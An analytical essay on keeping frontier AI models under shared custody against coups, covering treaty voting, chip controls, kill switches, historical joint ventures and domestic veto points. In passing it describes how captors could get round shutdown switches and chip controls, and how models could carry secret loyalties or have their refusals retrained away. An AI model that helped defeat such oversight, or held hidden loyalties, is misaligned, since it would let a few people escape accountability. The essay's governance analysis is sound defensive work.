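The agreement is stable as long as the expected value of breaking it is less than 1, where 1 is the value of keeping it. Suppose both sides value winning 1.5 times as much as the agreement and see a 10% risk of catastrophe in a race. A violator with a 60% chance of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, so it does better by keeping the agreement. The break-even chance of winning is about 74%. Aarne and Petrie give it as 75% in their main text, but at 75% the result is 1.01, which slightly favors breaking the agreement.

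Suppose a new ruler values winning three times as much as the agreement. With the same 10% risk, the break-even chance of winning falls to 37%. In this model, even a state that gains no head start from a violation has roughly a 50% chance of winning. Violating the agreement is then worth 3 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, compared with 1 for keeping it, so the new ruler would break it however quickly the partners could detect the violation.

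Only a much greater fear of catastrophe would change that. The table shows how high the perceived risk must be for the agreement to stay stable.

| Value of winning | 50% chance for the first violator | 60% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the agreement | Stable at any risk | Stable at any risk | Above 11% |
| 2 times | Any risk above zero | Above 17% | Above 33% |
| 3 times | Above 33% | Above 44% | Above 56% |

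Aarne and Petrie also give an incorrect shortcut: the agreement is stable, whatever the first violator's chances of winning, if the risk of catastrophe exceeds 1 divided by the value of winning. Their own formula gives a threshold of 1 minus that fraction. For a ruler who values winning three times as much as keeping the agreement, the threshold is 67%, not 33%. At a 40% risk, such a ruler, if sure of winning the race, would get 3 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 from cheating, compared with 1 from keeping the agreement.

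A factor of three isn't extreme. Aarne and Petrie estimate that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would value winning between 2 and 10 times as much as the agreement. For a state mostly indifferent to further gains, the figure would be near 1, and they treat 1.5 as a reasonable balance between the two. A figure of 1.5 may suit a secure democracy, but someone who has just taken power by force could face prison or death if things stay as they are. The model measures the value of winning relative to the status quo, so a ruler with a shaky hold on power has a higher ratio even if he doesn't want to conquer anyone.

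The partners' fear of the new ruler can also break the agreement. Suppose a partner values an intact agreement at 1 and winning at 1.5, sees a 10% risk of catastrophe if the agreement breaks, and expects whoever moves first to have a 60% chance of winning. Its expected value is 0.81 if it moves first and 0.54 if the new ruler does. Once it thinks there is more than a 41% chance that the new ruler will cheat, it does better by cheating first. A coup could therefore end the agreement before the new ruler has done anything with its chips.

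Partners could try to make staying in the agreement more attractive. Aarne and Petrie mention concessions as a way to persuade a leading state to join, and the same approach might keep a new ruler from leaving. If he values winning at three times the agreement, sees a 10% risk in cheating and has a 60% chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.62 times as much to him as the agreement. The partners would then have to make the agreement at least 62% more valuable to him, which would reward him for seizing power.

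These results depend heavily on what the model leaves out. It gives defeat by other humans the same value, 0, as nuclear war or extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would usually prefer defeat, so the model may make cheating look less attractive than it is. The model also has only two players, who start equally strong. It is most useful for showing that an agreement designed around the founders' preferences may not suit their successors.

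### Why verification alone may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that physically blocks violations may break down sooner than one that only reveals them. When a state violates a verification agreement, its rivals still have unrestricted chips and can respond as soon as they find out. But if the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to bypass the controls can race ahead while the others work out how to remove the limits on their own chips.

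Suppose cheating gives the first violator a 55% chance of winning under verification and an 80% chance under a ruleset. If winning is valued at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, cheating is worth 0.74 under verification and 1.08 under the ruleset. A government would therefore have reason to break the ruleset but not the verification agreement, even though the ruleset has stronger controls.

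Rulesets may have some advantages over verification. Verification leaves each state with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so the end of the agreement could set off a sudden and dangerous race. A state that violated a ruleset might have to tamper with chips one by one, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie also accept that rulesets would be more stable if a few hours of forbidden computing could do catastrophic damage or give one state a decisive advantage, though in 2025 they found that scenario implausible.

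Their argument applies better to two superpowers than to a custody arrangement, because it relies on the partners having enough chips to compete once the agreement fails. In Forethought's nine-country proposal, half the data centres would be in the United States, so the other members might learn about an American violation immediately and still be unable to match it. Verification alone also wouldn't stop new rulers from using the chips they had captured, which is what custody is meant to prevent.

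### Chip controls and repression

A government that can deny licences to a foreign army can also deny them to a university or an opposition newspaper. Aarne and Petrie warn that licences issued by a user's own government would give it substantially more power over individual users, which it could abuse. A leader dismantling checks on his office might find the control system more useful than any single AI model.

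Under the proposed safeguards, enforcement would apply only to specialised AI chips, never to phones or personal computers. States would use the system only against genuine threats to international security, and could write that limit into their laws or constitutions. Changing the rules would require the consent of several states, and the baseline ruleset would protect small-scale computing.

Users would also know what they were revealing during verification and could refuse. Another safeguard is to replace individual licences with a region lock, which lets a chip work only if it can show that it is close enough to an authorised server. The server's owner could then shut down the chips in an area but couldn't single out one user there.

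Some of these protections would weaken if a leader eroded the checks on their own power. A leader who controls the courts can reinterpret a legal limit on the system, and the right to refuse verification offers little protection if the police arrest people who use it. Safeguards that depend on foreign signatures or on code inside the chip would be harder to remove.

One of those safeguards conflicts with custody. If chips accept a licence from any one of several states, a friendly foreign government can keep dissidents' chips running, but new rulers can keep theirs running too. A designer could leave small clusters alone and require several foreign signatures for the largest data centres. That would protect a newspaper with a few servers, but an opposition movement would still have no frontier system to match the government's.

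Aarne and Petrie argue that governments will impose some kind of oversight anyway if they come to see AI as a danger on the scale of nuclear weapons, and that flexHEG could make that oversight more private and less one-sided. But people would have more to fear if governments built the enforcement machinery before the safeguards. That could well happen, since the baseline ruleset is among the hardest parts to build.

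### Location tracking in American law

The United States is moving toward tracking chips, mainly to prevent smuggling to China, but hasn't yet required them to enforce any limits. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who once designed chips, originally planned a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a co-sponsor, was milder. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft did not require kill switches and left more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, for later study.

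In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That version let the commerce secretary waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and that periodic inspections could count as one. She objects that predictable inspections would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

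The bill also allows electronic location checks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, which returns cryptographic proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

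In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports*, 2026). He concedes they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm it.

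On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign *neoclouds*, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software reads data from the servers and sends it to a service Nvidia runs, with cryptographic checks on the two newest generations of chips. It already covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

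The bill got past the last major obstacle in its negotiations on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had yet to vote on the final package. If the Act becomes law, it will help officials find diverted chips but won't let them switch the chips off.

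Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need operating licences and would check them before going online. If Washington alone issued the licences, a new American regime could keep all its own chips running and shut down those its allies had bought. In that case, Foster's plan would strengthen the government that shared custody might need to restrain.

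### China's backdoor accusation

Foreign governments noticed that possibility before any such law existed. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claimed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. It published no technical evidence with the summons.

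Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that kill switches would be a security weakness, because hackers and hostile governments could learn to use them. China may have made the accusation partly as a bargaining move, since it also wanted to promote its own chips. But even without proof of a backdoor, China could worry about American legislation that would require something similar.

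FlexHEG differs from a secret backdoor because its rules are public and several states control changes to them, but this matters only if buyers can check the hardware. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they warn that flaws in a physical enclosure may be even harder to spot. They propose either open designs with a published justification for every choice or a new design that rival states develop together.

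If the rivals can't cooperate that closely, each device could contain two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and work only when their outputs match. Neither bloc could then use a backdoor in its own processor to get around the rules. But either could build in a fault that made the outputs disagree, and use it to lock the other's chips. The device could also have several nested enclosures from different makers. Aarne and Petrie think it would be tolerable if security costs rose, for example, from 5% to 10% of the device's price.

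## Owning and siting the data centres jointly

Even when several governments hold the keys to a model, its chips are in a data centre where one government controls the nearby police and soldiers. Joint ownership gives each owner a say in how to run the data centre and a legal claim against a partner that takes it over. The choice of site determines how much that partner can seize.

### Counting the votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

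Forethought calls its proposed nine-country project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation whose rules inspired it. Five of the founders already share intelligence closely, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. The nine countries would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the models. Members would need the project's permission for any very large training run outside it.

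The founders would divide the equity, which also determines votes, as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that haven't trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote

The American majority is enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. According to Forethought's summary of the plan, they also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

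The United States and the eight other founders have 67% between them, a third of a percentage point more than they need. If the eight held equal stakes, each would have just under 1.9%, so one refusal would leave the rest with 65.1% and Washington would have to find votes elsewhere.

That seems a strong check if all 100 percentage points of equity count as votes. Forethought's draft treaty leaves this open, and the result would be completely different if some of them did not.

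| Shares that count as votes | Total | American share of the votes | Further points needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All except the 23 for sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Companies can't vote. If they buy all 23 points and the treaty counts only votes that someone can cast, the United States has 52 votes out of 77, enough to pass major decisions by itself. The same is true on the project's first day, before it has sold any shares, unless unsold shares count towards the total. Other countries would have to buy just over one of the 23 points to bring the American share below two-thirds, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78.

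It is also unclear whether the 10 points carry votes. Votes follow equity, which suggests that countries in good standing can vote, but the draft lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership. The draft also has no rule on abstentions. If the two-thirds requirement applies only to votes cast, a few absent delegations could let Washington decide the outcome.

The requirement for six founders to agree would protect the partners under any of these counts, but the draft treaty's voting clause leaves it out. Under that clause and the 77-point count, the United States could amend the treaty alone, including any article that protected its partners. The draft also omits the kill switches and the divided weights. These omissions are probably drafting gaps, since Forethought expects many of the draft's specifics to be wrong. A government negotiating a real treaty would still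 have to insist that the voting clause include the founders' rule.

Even with that correction, the partners' votes can stop the United States from acting through the project but can't make the project act against the United States. Enforcing the agreement is a major decision, and the other shareholders have at most 48 votes out of 100, so a new American regime could veto any penalty against itself. Budgets, staffing and security at the sites aren't on the list of major decisions, so Washington could apparently choose the guards by simple majority.

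After a change of regime in Washington, then, the partners would have to rely on steps they could take without a vote.

### What the original Intelsat shared

Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the United States decided to build a satellite network with other countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that votes depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system.

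Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% if the members hadn't agreed after 60 days. If those three countries sided with the United States, European governments could therefore delay a launch but couldn't stop it.

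An approval requirement that falls over time works well against blocking, but it would be a very bad rule for unlocking weights, because new rulers with one or two allies could wait until it fell low enough for them to meet.

American control also shrank, as expected. Agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat over the following six years. The United States had accepted that its control would shrink because it cared most about early choices, particularly the type of satellite. A country that expects its lead in AI to grow has less reason to give up later control in exchange for early influence.

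Intelsat remained an intergovernmental organisation until it was privatised in 2001, and some of its members changed regime before then. Spain, one of the first signatories, became a democracy after Franco's death in 1975, and Iran had its revolution in 1979. Neither event endangered the network. The satellites were in orbit and each member owned its ground stations, so a new government could take over the station on its soil without gaining control of anyone else's.

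Intelsat is good evidence that allies will accept unequal votes, but weak evidence about what happens when a host turns hostile. Its dominant member never changed regime, and soldiers could not have seized its satellites by storming a building, as they could with AI data centres.

### American, allied and bridge-power sites

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a partnership that would give the United States even more control. It would bring together the American government, allied democracies and leading companies. The main computing sites would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield expects the American government to make the decisions after consulting the other members, whose main protection would be the ability to leave.

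*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, proposes a project that excludes the United States and China. The member states, which it calls bridge powers, would build a few core sites, fewer than one per member, and use as little computing as possible that is foreign-owned or located in non-member countries. They could rent computing at first, but the blueprint describes renting as a growing source of vulnerability.

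| Proposal | Members | Where the chips stand | Who decides | Rules on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI | The United States and eight allies at first; others can join, including China | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Weighted votes, 52% of equity American | None in the draft |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, allied democracies and companies | The United States | Washington, after consultation | Allies can withdraw |
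| Oxford blueprint | Bridge powers | A few core sites in member states | For the founders to settle | None |

The right to leave gives allies some influence while a project still needs their money, chips or scientists, but much less after they have paid for the buildings. An ally that withdrew from Belfield's partnership after an American coup would leave the new rulers with the data centres and the models in them.

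Belfield mentions a precedent in which Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. This happened even without a change of regime.

His plan contains one possible safeguard, though he doesn't present it as one. After the first training run, the project might send copies of the weights to licensed organisations in each participating country, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to power stations. Allies would then keep a working model if the US government turned hostile. But any of those countries could also have a coup, and its new rulers would then have a copy.

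Belfield prefers one country for practical reasons. Training across several sites is less efficient. In one experiment he cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train that way. More sites also mean more places to guard and make it harder to show rivals that nobody is running a secret project.

The Oxford blueprint does better against a change of regime in Washington, because the new rulers would have no authority over its sites. They could still cut off supplies, since the partnership would depend on American chips for years. The blueprint also puts no limits on what Washington does with American models. Its benefit is a second frontier system under different governments, which would make exclusive access less likely.

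That system would be hard to build. American clusters held about 1.08 million high-end chips, or their equivalent, in October 2025 by the blueprint's count, while the other six G7 countries together held 79,000. Because the system would have so few core sites, most members would also have to trust a neighbour's future governments, as America's partners would have to trust future American governments in the other two plans.

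Spreading the sites across countries limits how much a new regime can capture. Suppose a project has a million chips, half of them in the United States and the rest divided evenly among eight other countries. A new regime in one of the eight would capture 62,500 chips. If each copy of a two-terabyte model needs eleven chips, that regime could run about 5,700 copies, provided it also had readable weights. Under the same conditions, a new American regime could run about 45,000. Siting half the chips elsewhere is therefore a good precaution against a coup in one of the eight, but it still leaves the United States with a very large system.

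### Eurodif after the Iranian revolution

Governments have jointly owned uranium enrichment plants for half a century, and one of these partnerships, Eurodif, went through a revolution in a partner state. Eurodif was a French company with foreign shareholders that enriched uranium at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, for use in power stations. The foreign shareholders helped pay for the plant and bought fuel from it but took no part in running it, so they had no access to the technology.

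France had fought to host the plant. The French senator Genton (1980), in *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif*, acknowledged that the Belgian and Italian sites were as good or better on economic and technical grounds and that Italy offered larger tax breaks. France prevailed because its Atomic Energy Commission owned the enrichment process. French firms then received 75% of the orders for the plant, which cost 15 billion francs. For Genton, a French site also had the advantages of protecting the secrets of the process and removing the political risk of depending on a plant abroad, though it removed that risk only for France.

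Iran joined Eurodif after the company's creation in November 1973, although Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists Iran among the founders. Iran held 40% of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company that held 25% of Eurodif, so it had an indirect stake of 10%. French state companies had a majority. The Shah also lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion, and in 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

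In June 1979, a few months after the revolution, Iran told Eurodif's board that it would not honour its contracts, according to Genton, and it stopped meeting its obligations as a shareholder. Eurodif sought arbitration and asked a Paris court to freeze the $1 billion that France owed Iran. The court agreed, and officials carried out the order in October. *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* records that the court provisionally set the amount at nine billion francs, roughly what Eurodif expected to lose over the following decade.

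The dispute lasted twelve years and became linked to the fate of French hostages in Lebanon. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that France had made the final repayment after their release, but by September 1989 France had repaid only $630 million and the two governments were about to start monthly talks (MEES, *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations*, 1989).

In July 1991 the French and Iranian foreign ministers were ready to sign an agreement in Paris when Iran asked for enriched uranium. French newspapers reported that France refused. The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* notes that Iran had no working nuclear power station to use it in. The two countries settled at the end of that year. Arms Control Today puts Iran's total reimbursement at $1.6 billion, including interest.

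Iran kept its shares, but they no longer entitled it to anything useful. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. By then UN sanctions had led France to block even Iran's dividends.

From a custody designer's point of view, this went well, because a partner changed regime and its new rulers got neither the plant nor its product. They had nothing to seize on their own soil, and a French court could reach the money their country had lent. But this was a weaker test than it looks, because the new rulers didn't want the fuel when they withdrew in 1979, and France didn't have to refuse them until later.

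Arms Control Today reports that Iran treats the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and uses it to argue for enriching its own uranium. A state that loses access to a shared AI model could draw the same conclusion and train its own.

The protection also depended on who hosted the plant. If France had changed regime, its new rulers would have had the plant, the engineers and Iran's $1 billion. Iran's 10% stake would have given it a claim to argue in a French court. In the nine-country AI project, the partners worry most about the main host, so their position is closer to Iran's than to France's.

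The partner countries could improve the arrangement by making the host deposit money where they can seize it. The United States might place a large bond in several partner countries and lose it if American forces took over the shared data centres. But sovereign immunity often protects a state's property from foreign courts, and the case report *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021) shows that judges had to decide whether it covered the frozen loan. The United States would therefore have to waive that immunity in advance, in the treaty. Even then, a ruler who expected AI to secure his power might be willing to lose the bond.

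### Urenco's separate plants

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands took part in the early Eurodif talks, then left to enrich uranium with centrifuges and created Urenco. Urenco operates under a treaty between its member governments, whereas Eurodif operated under the law of its host country. Arms Control Today describes Urenco's arrangement as more equal, because Eurodif's partners lacked the technical information to judge decisions about the plant. Urenco built enrichment plants in all three countries, so no single government could take its whole capacity.

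Urenco, the uranium enrichment company set up by Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, shows that equal partners can run a sensitive technology together for decades. But none of the three has had a change of regime since they signed their treaty in 1970, so nobody knows whether the company's rules would survive a coup in one of them.

Wider access to the technology created a different danger. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. This happened without a government turning hostile or soldiers getting involved. An AI partnership that gives every member full technical knowledge can judge its sites better but will find it harder to keep that knowledge from leaking.

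### The Suez Canal Company in 1956

Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal is the clearest case of a host taking a jointly owned asset after a change of regime. Army officers overthrew Egypt's king in July 1952. The canal ran through Egyptian territory, but a company with its head office in Paris operated it under a concession due to end in November 1968. The British government owned 44% of the company's shares, and French investors owned most of the rest. An international convention of 1888 guaranteed free passage for ships.

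The new rulers left the company alone for four years. British troops guarded the canal zone until June 1956, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser nationalised the company about six weeks after the last of them left. The United States and Britain had just withdrawn their offers to help pay for a dam at Aswan, and he wanted to use the canal's tolls to finance it.

On 26 July Nasser announced the nationalisation in a speech in Alexandria. When he mentioned Ferdinand de Lesseps, the canal's French developer, his men took it as their signal to take over the company's offices. The company was legally Egyptian, so he nationalised it with an ordinary Egyptian law. Under that law, shareholders were to receive the latest closing price on the Paris stock exchange, and employees who left their posts faced prison.

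The owners still had some leverage because the canal needed skilled pilots, many of whom were foreign. In mid-September, most of the foreign pilots quit with the company's support, and the British and French governments expected this to disrupt traffic. But Egyptian pilots and newly hired foreigners kept the ships moving.

Force didn't work either. Israel attacked at the end of October, and Britain and France joined in, but American pressure made the British and French withdraw by Christmas. Egypt had sunk ships in the canal, which stayed closed to normal traffic until spring 1957. Egypt kept the canal, but in July 1958 it agreed to pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds, and the company kept its assets abroad.

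Joint ownership therefore got the shareholders some money two years after the seizure, while the host could use the canal almost at once. The seizure also came four years after the coup. Partners in an AI project might likewise relax if a new regime honoured every agreement for that long, as foreign guards went home and local staff learned to run the site.

The missing pilots correspond to the engineers an AI partnership might withdraw after a seizure. Withdrawing them would probably hinder new rulers who wanted to develop a better model. But running the existing one takes fewer experts, and a country that had hosted the site for years would have trained some of its own.

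Legal immunity would add little protection for the site. Governments can agree that an international organisation's premises are inviolable, as embassies are, but a new regime can ignore that agreement. In November 1979 Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's new government let them hold it for more than a year.

### Switching off a captured data centre

The owners of a data centre, unlike those of a canal, might be able to disable it from abroad. Forethought doesn't explain how its proposed kill switches would work, and concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly wouldn't accept them.

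Remote locks have stopped soldiers from using stolen equipment at least once. In 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and shipped some of it to Chechnya. Nobody there could start the machines because the dealer had locked them remotely, though CNN's source said the thieves were already looking for a way around the lock.

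The soldiers in Melitopol apparently didn't expect a lock, but plotters who planned to capture an AI data centre would have read about its shutdown switch in a public treaty. They could cut the cables before foreign leaders had time to order a shutdown, and a switch that waits for a command would then do nothing. The partners would instead need to issue short operating licences, so that a site that was cut off would shut down when its licence expired. An ordinary network failure could also shut it down.

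Stopped chips also remain in the building, where the new rulers' engineers can spend years trying to restart them. To prevent this, the partners could make the chips destroy themselves. Suppose each chip costs $30,000 and the United States hosts half a million. A foreign prime minister would have to decide within hours, on confused reports of troops in Washington, whether to destroy $15 billion of equipment in the country that defends her own. Many leaders would wait for better information. In a case of executive aggrandizement, the decision might never seem justified at any one moment.

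Erasing only the model's keys would be much easier to order, though it would leave the new rulers with intact chips. If the report turned out to be false, the partners could release the keys again and lose a few hours' work.

The partners also have to decide how many leaders must agree to use the switch. If each of nine leaders carries the same independent 10% risk as the holders in the key-sharing example, letting any one of them use the switch creates a 61% risk of blocking. Requiring three of the nine reduces that to about 5%, but the three would have to agree quickly in an emergency.

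New American rulers would also inherit a shutdown switch. If a single leader could use it to shut down individual sites, they could turn off the partners' half of the project and keep their own half running. A rule requiring three governments to agree would prevent this unless two other governments went along with it.

Forethought suggests an alternative that Washington might find easier to accept. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its share if it thought the others were breaking the agreement. The protection would depend on where each founder's chips were. If ownership followed equity, the United States would own 52% of the chips and host 50%, so it could own every chip on its territory. Its partners could then destroy only chips outside the United States, which would help the new rulers. The threat would work only if the partners owned a large share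 of the chips on American soil and could reach them.

Even a perfect switch would cover only the project's own buildings. The *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75% in 2025. Forethought's draft restricts large training runs outside the project but leaves companies free to buy chips and run models. New rulers who could read the weights could commandeer a commercial data centre without a foreign switch to run the model.

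The data centres outside the United States may be the partners' most dependable protection, because using them doesn't require access to a captured building. Without the Americans, any six of the other eight founders could still unlock the model under the two-thirds rule, provided that their shares and an encrypted copy of the model were kept in their own countries. They would have half the project's chips, although spread over eight countries, and would need engineers who knew the system. Many such engineers would work for American contractors, so the partners would have to train their own staff before any crisis.

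Some partners could also stop supplying the American chip industry. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea make other essential parts. Forethought lists a supply cut among the threats that might persuade the United States to join. After a seizure, a cut would slow the new rulers' next generation of data centres, but the current generation would keep running. Belfield doubts that East Asian allies could act independently if Washington threatened to stop defending them against China, and a new American regime could make that threat immediately.

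## Vetoes inside the holding state

An official, judge or engineer in the holding state may see an order to misuse a model well before any foreign partner hears of it, and may be able to refuse. A *veto point* is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop an action. States can create veto points by law or contract, and developers can train a model to refuse. But domestic key holders, unlike foreign ones, live under the new rulers, who may be able to dismiss or arrest them.

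Vetoes matter most for releasing and retraining a model. Releasing a model means letting a copy of its weights leave protected servers. Retraining matters because whoever does it can change whom the model obeys. The table gives rough judgements of how well each veto would withstand attempts by a head of government to remove it, in a country whose courts still worked at the start.

| Veto | Who can remove it | How fast | Would others notice? |
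|---|---|---|---|
| Several officials must sign | Whoever appoints them | Hours to weeks | Yes, if someone resigns in protest; perhaps not, if loyalists arrive one by one |
| The legislature must consent | A loyal majority, or troops who keep members out | One vote or one night | Yes |
| A judge must consent | A leader and legislature who pack the court | Months to years | Yes, though secret rulings stay hidden |
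| Independent auditors must approve | Whoever appoints them or controls their access | A day | Yes, if they lose their jobs; less so, if they lose access |
| Staff can refuse or report | Managers, by dismissing people or automating their work | Days for one person, years for a workforce | Perhaps not, if automation is gradual |
| Contract terms forbid some uses | The state, by switching supplier or compelling this one | Days to months | Usually, unless the contract is secret |
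| The model refuses | Anyone with the weights, some chips and a few engineers | Hours to days | Only if outsiders can monitor the training |

### Officials, legislators and judges

A rule that several officials must approve any retraining resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. It can stop one rogue official, but a leader can replace anyone who refuses. On 20 October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order that evening. The refusals still caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor within two weeks. A veto that a leader can quickly override may therefore be worth having if the override is public.

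Cryptographic keys could make the officials harder to replace. Suppose the machines accept a retraining job only if three of five officials have signed it with a threshold signature. If the leader dismisses one of them, the successor takes office but has no key share until enough of the other holders agree to issue one. The leader could still order engineers to rebuild the system without the check, but that would take longer than replacing an official and involve more witnesses.

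Legislatures can act quickly when their members want to. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops into parliament. About two and a half hours later, the 190 members who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end it, and Yoon gave way before dawn. The opposition had a majority, and many soldiers made little effort to stop the vote. Armed robots controlled by the president might have obstructed it more forcefully. A leader who is gradually removing checks often already has a majority, which makes legislative consent a formality.

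Judges are harder to replace, but they may hear only one side. The American court that approves intelligence surveillance in secret rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Officials often revised or withdrew weak applications before a formal refusal, so the low rejection rate overstates the court's leniency. Still, a judge who hears only from the government has little chance of discovering that "national security" is a pretext in a request to retrain a model. A custody arrangement could require an independent expert to argue against each request.

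### Auditors and staff

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government put all development of human-level AI under its direct control. She proposes that Congress authorize a board of technical experts to approve or reject the training of new models and any expansion of what a system may do. Auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team would support the board. Developers would have to show that the work was safe before each new stage, and both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

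Her main concern is losing control of the AI itself, though the project would also plan for internal power grabs. A board could help with both problems if its members kept their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, in one evening, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. The dismissals were highly visible, but that didn't protect the inspectors. Eight of them sued, and in September a judge ruled that Trump had broken the law but didn't reinstate them.

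Auditors who stay may also miss hidden changes to a model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) warn in *AI Integrity* that such changes can be difficult to detect and that methods for auditing models are still underdeveloped.

Staff are often the first to know of a problem, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a dissent channel that has to resolve complaints, not just record them. A surrogate would speak for complainants to keep their names secret. She also suggests extending legal protection to staff who disclose information when they reasonably believe that doing so would make a catastrophe less likely.

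Hastings-Woodhouse's model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could send it on. That works well for a warning about a foreign attack, but if the president is the threat, the warning needs to reach people he doesn't command, and no single agency should be able to hold it back. She would send reports to the board as well as to executive officials, which helps, but a designer worried about a coup would probably add the legislature and the foreign key holders.

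The staff veto also weakens as AI does more of the work. An engineer who is ordered to help a leader may refuse or tell a journalist. If a few executives direct AI systems that do the engineering, they may be the only people who know about the order.

### Spreading control of military and civilian AI

Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The limit would have to be low, because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. If a country had 100,000 armed robots and 2,000 were enough to take the capital, nobody should be able to command more than 2% of them alone. The rule would have to cover the commander-in-chief too, since fifty obedient commanders could otherwise each send 2% on his orders.

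Forethought also wants militaries to buy AI from several suppliers. If one of four equal suppliers had secretly made its systems loyal to its chief executive, three-quarters of the force could still resist. But having several suppliers offers much less protection if the systems are openly loyal to the head of state, since all four companies may have trained them to obey him.

A leader's lawyers could use a frontier model to search the constitution for loopholes, and a legislature with access to the same model would have a better chance of spotting the plan. Sharing access doesn't require sharing weights, because legislators could send queries to a protected server. But the executive could cut them off if it ran that server, so the legislature would need a supplier or a data centre that the executive doesn't control.

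Some of the safeguards Forethought proposes apply inside the companies. Security should hold even against senior executives, so that a chief executive can't quietly obtain a version of a model without safeguards. AI systems that do AI research should refuse to help anyone bypass security or insert secret loyalties, and several independent groups should test whether models follow these rules.

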